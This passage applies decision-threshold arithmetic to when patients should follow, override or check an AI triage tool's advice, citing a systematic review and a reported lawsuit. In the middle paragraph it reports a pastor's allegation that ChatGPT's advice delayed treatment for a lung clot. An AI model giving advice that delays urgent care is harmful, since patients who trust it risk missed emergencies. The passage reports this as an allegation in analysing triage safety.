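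A patient who counts only the harm to themselves will therefore go to hospital too readily. Suppose a missed emergency is 50 times as bad for the patient as a needless visit. The threshold is then 2%, so a patient with a 3% risk of an emergency should override advice to wait. If a needless visit harms other patients as much as it harms the visitor, the ratio falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 3.8%, so the same patient should wait. The harm to others grows as more people go, so advice that suits one patient can be bad when many people follow it.

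Patients may also underuse a tool's advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes a study by Judson and colleagues in which 53% of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have been right to stay away, but if "go now" means a 20% chance of an emergency, a patient needs good evidence to ignore it. The review found no serious harm attributable to the tools, though individuals have claimed harm. For example, eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports a Florida pastor's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a clot in his lung.

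Patients who doubt a chatbot's advice to wait can often phone a nurse or doctor, which is less trouble than going to hospital. The call can be treated as a test in the two-threshold model for medical tests. Suppose that a missed emergency is 30 times as bad as a needless visit, a call is a twentieth as bad, and the nurse recognises 90% of emergencies and tells 80% of other callers they can wait. Calling is then best when the chance of an emergency is between about 0.9% and 20%. A patient with a 3% risk should therefore phone, but should wait if no call is possible, because the threshold for going to hospital is then 3.2%.
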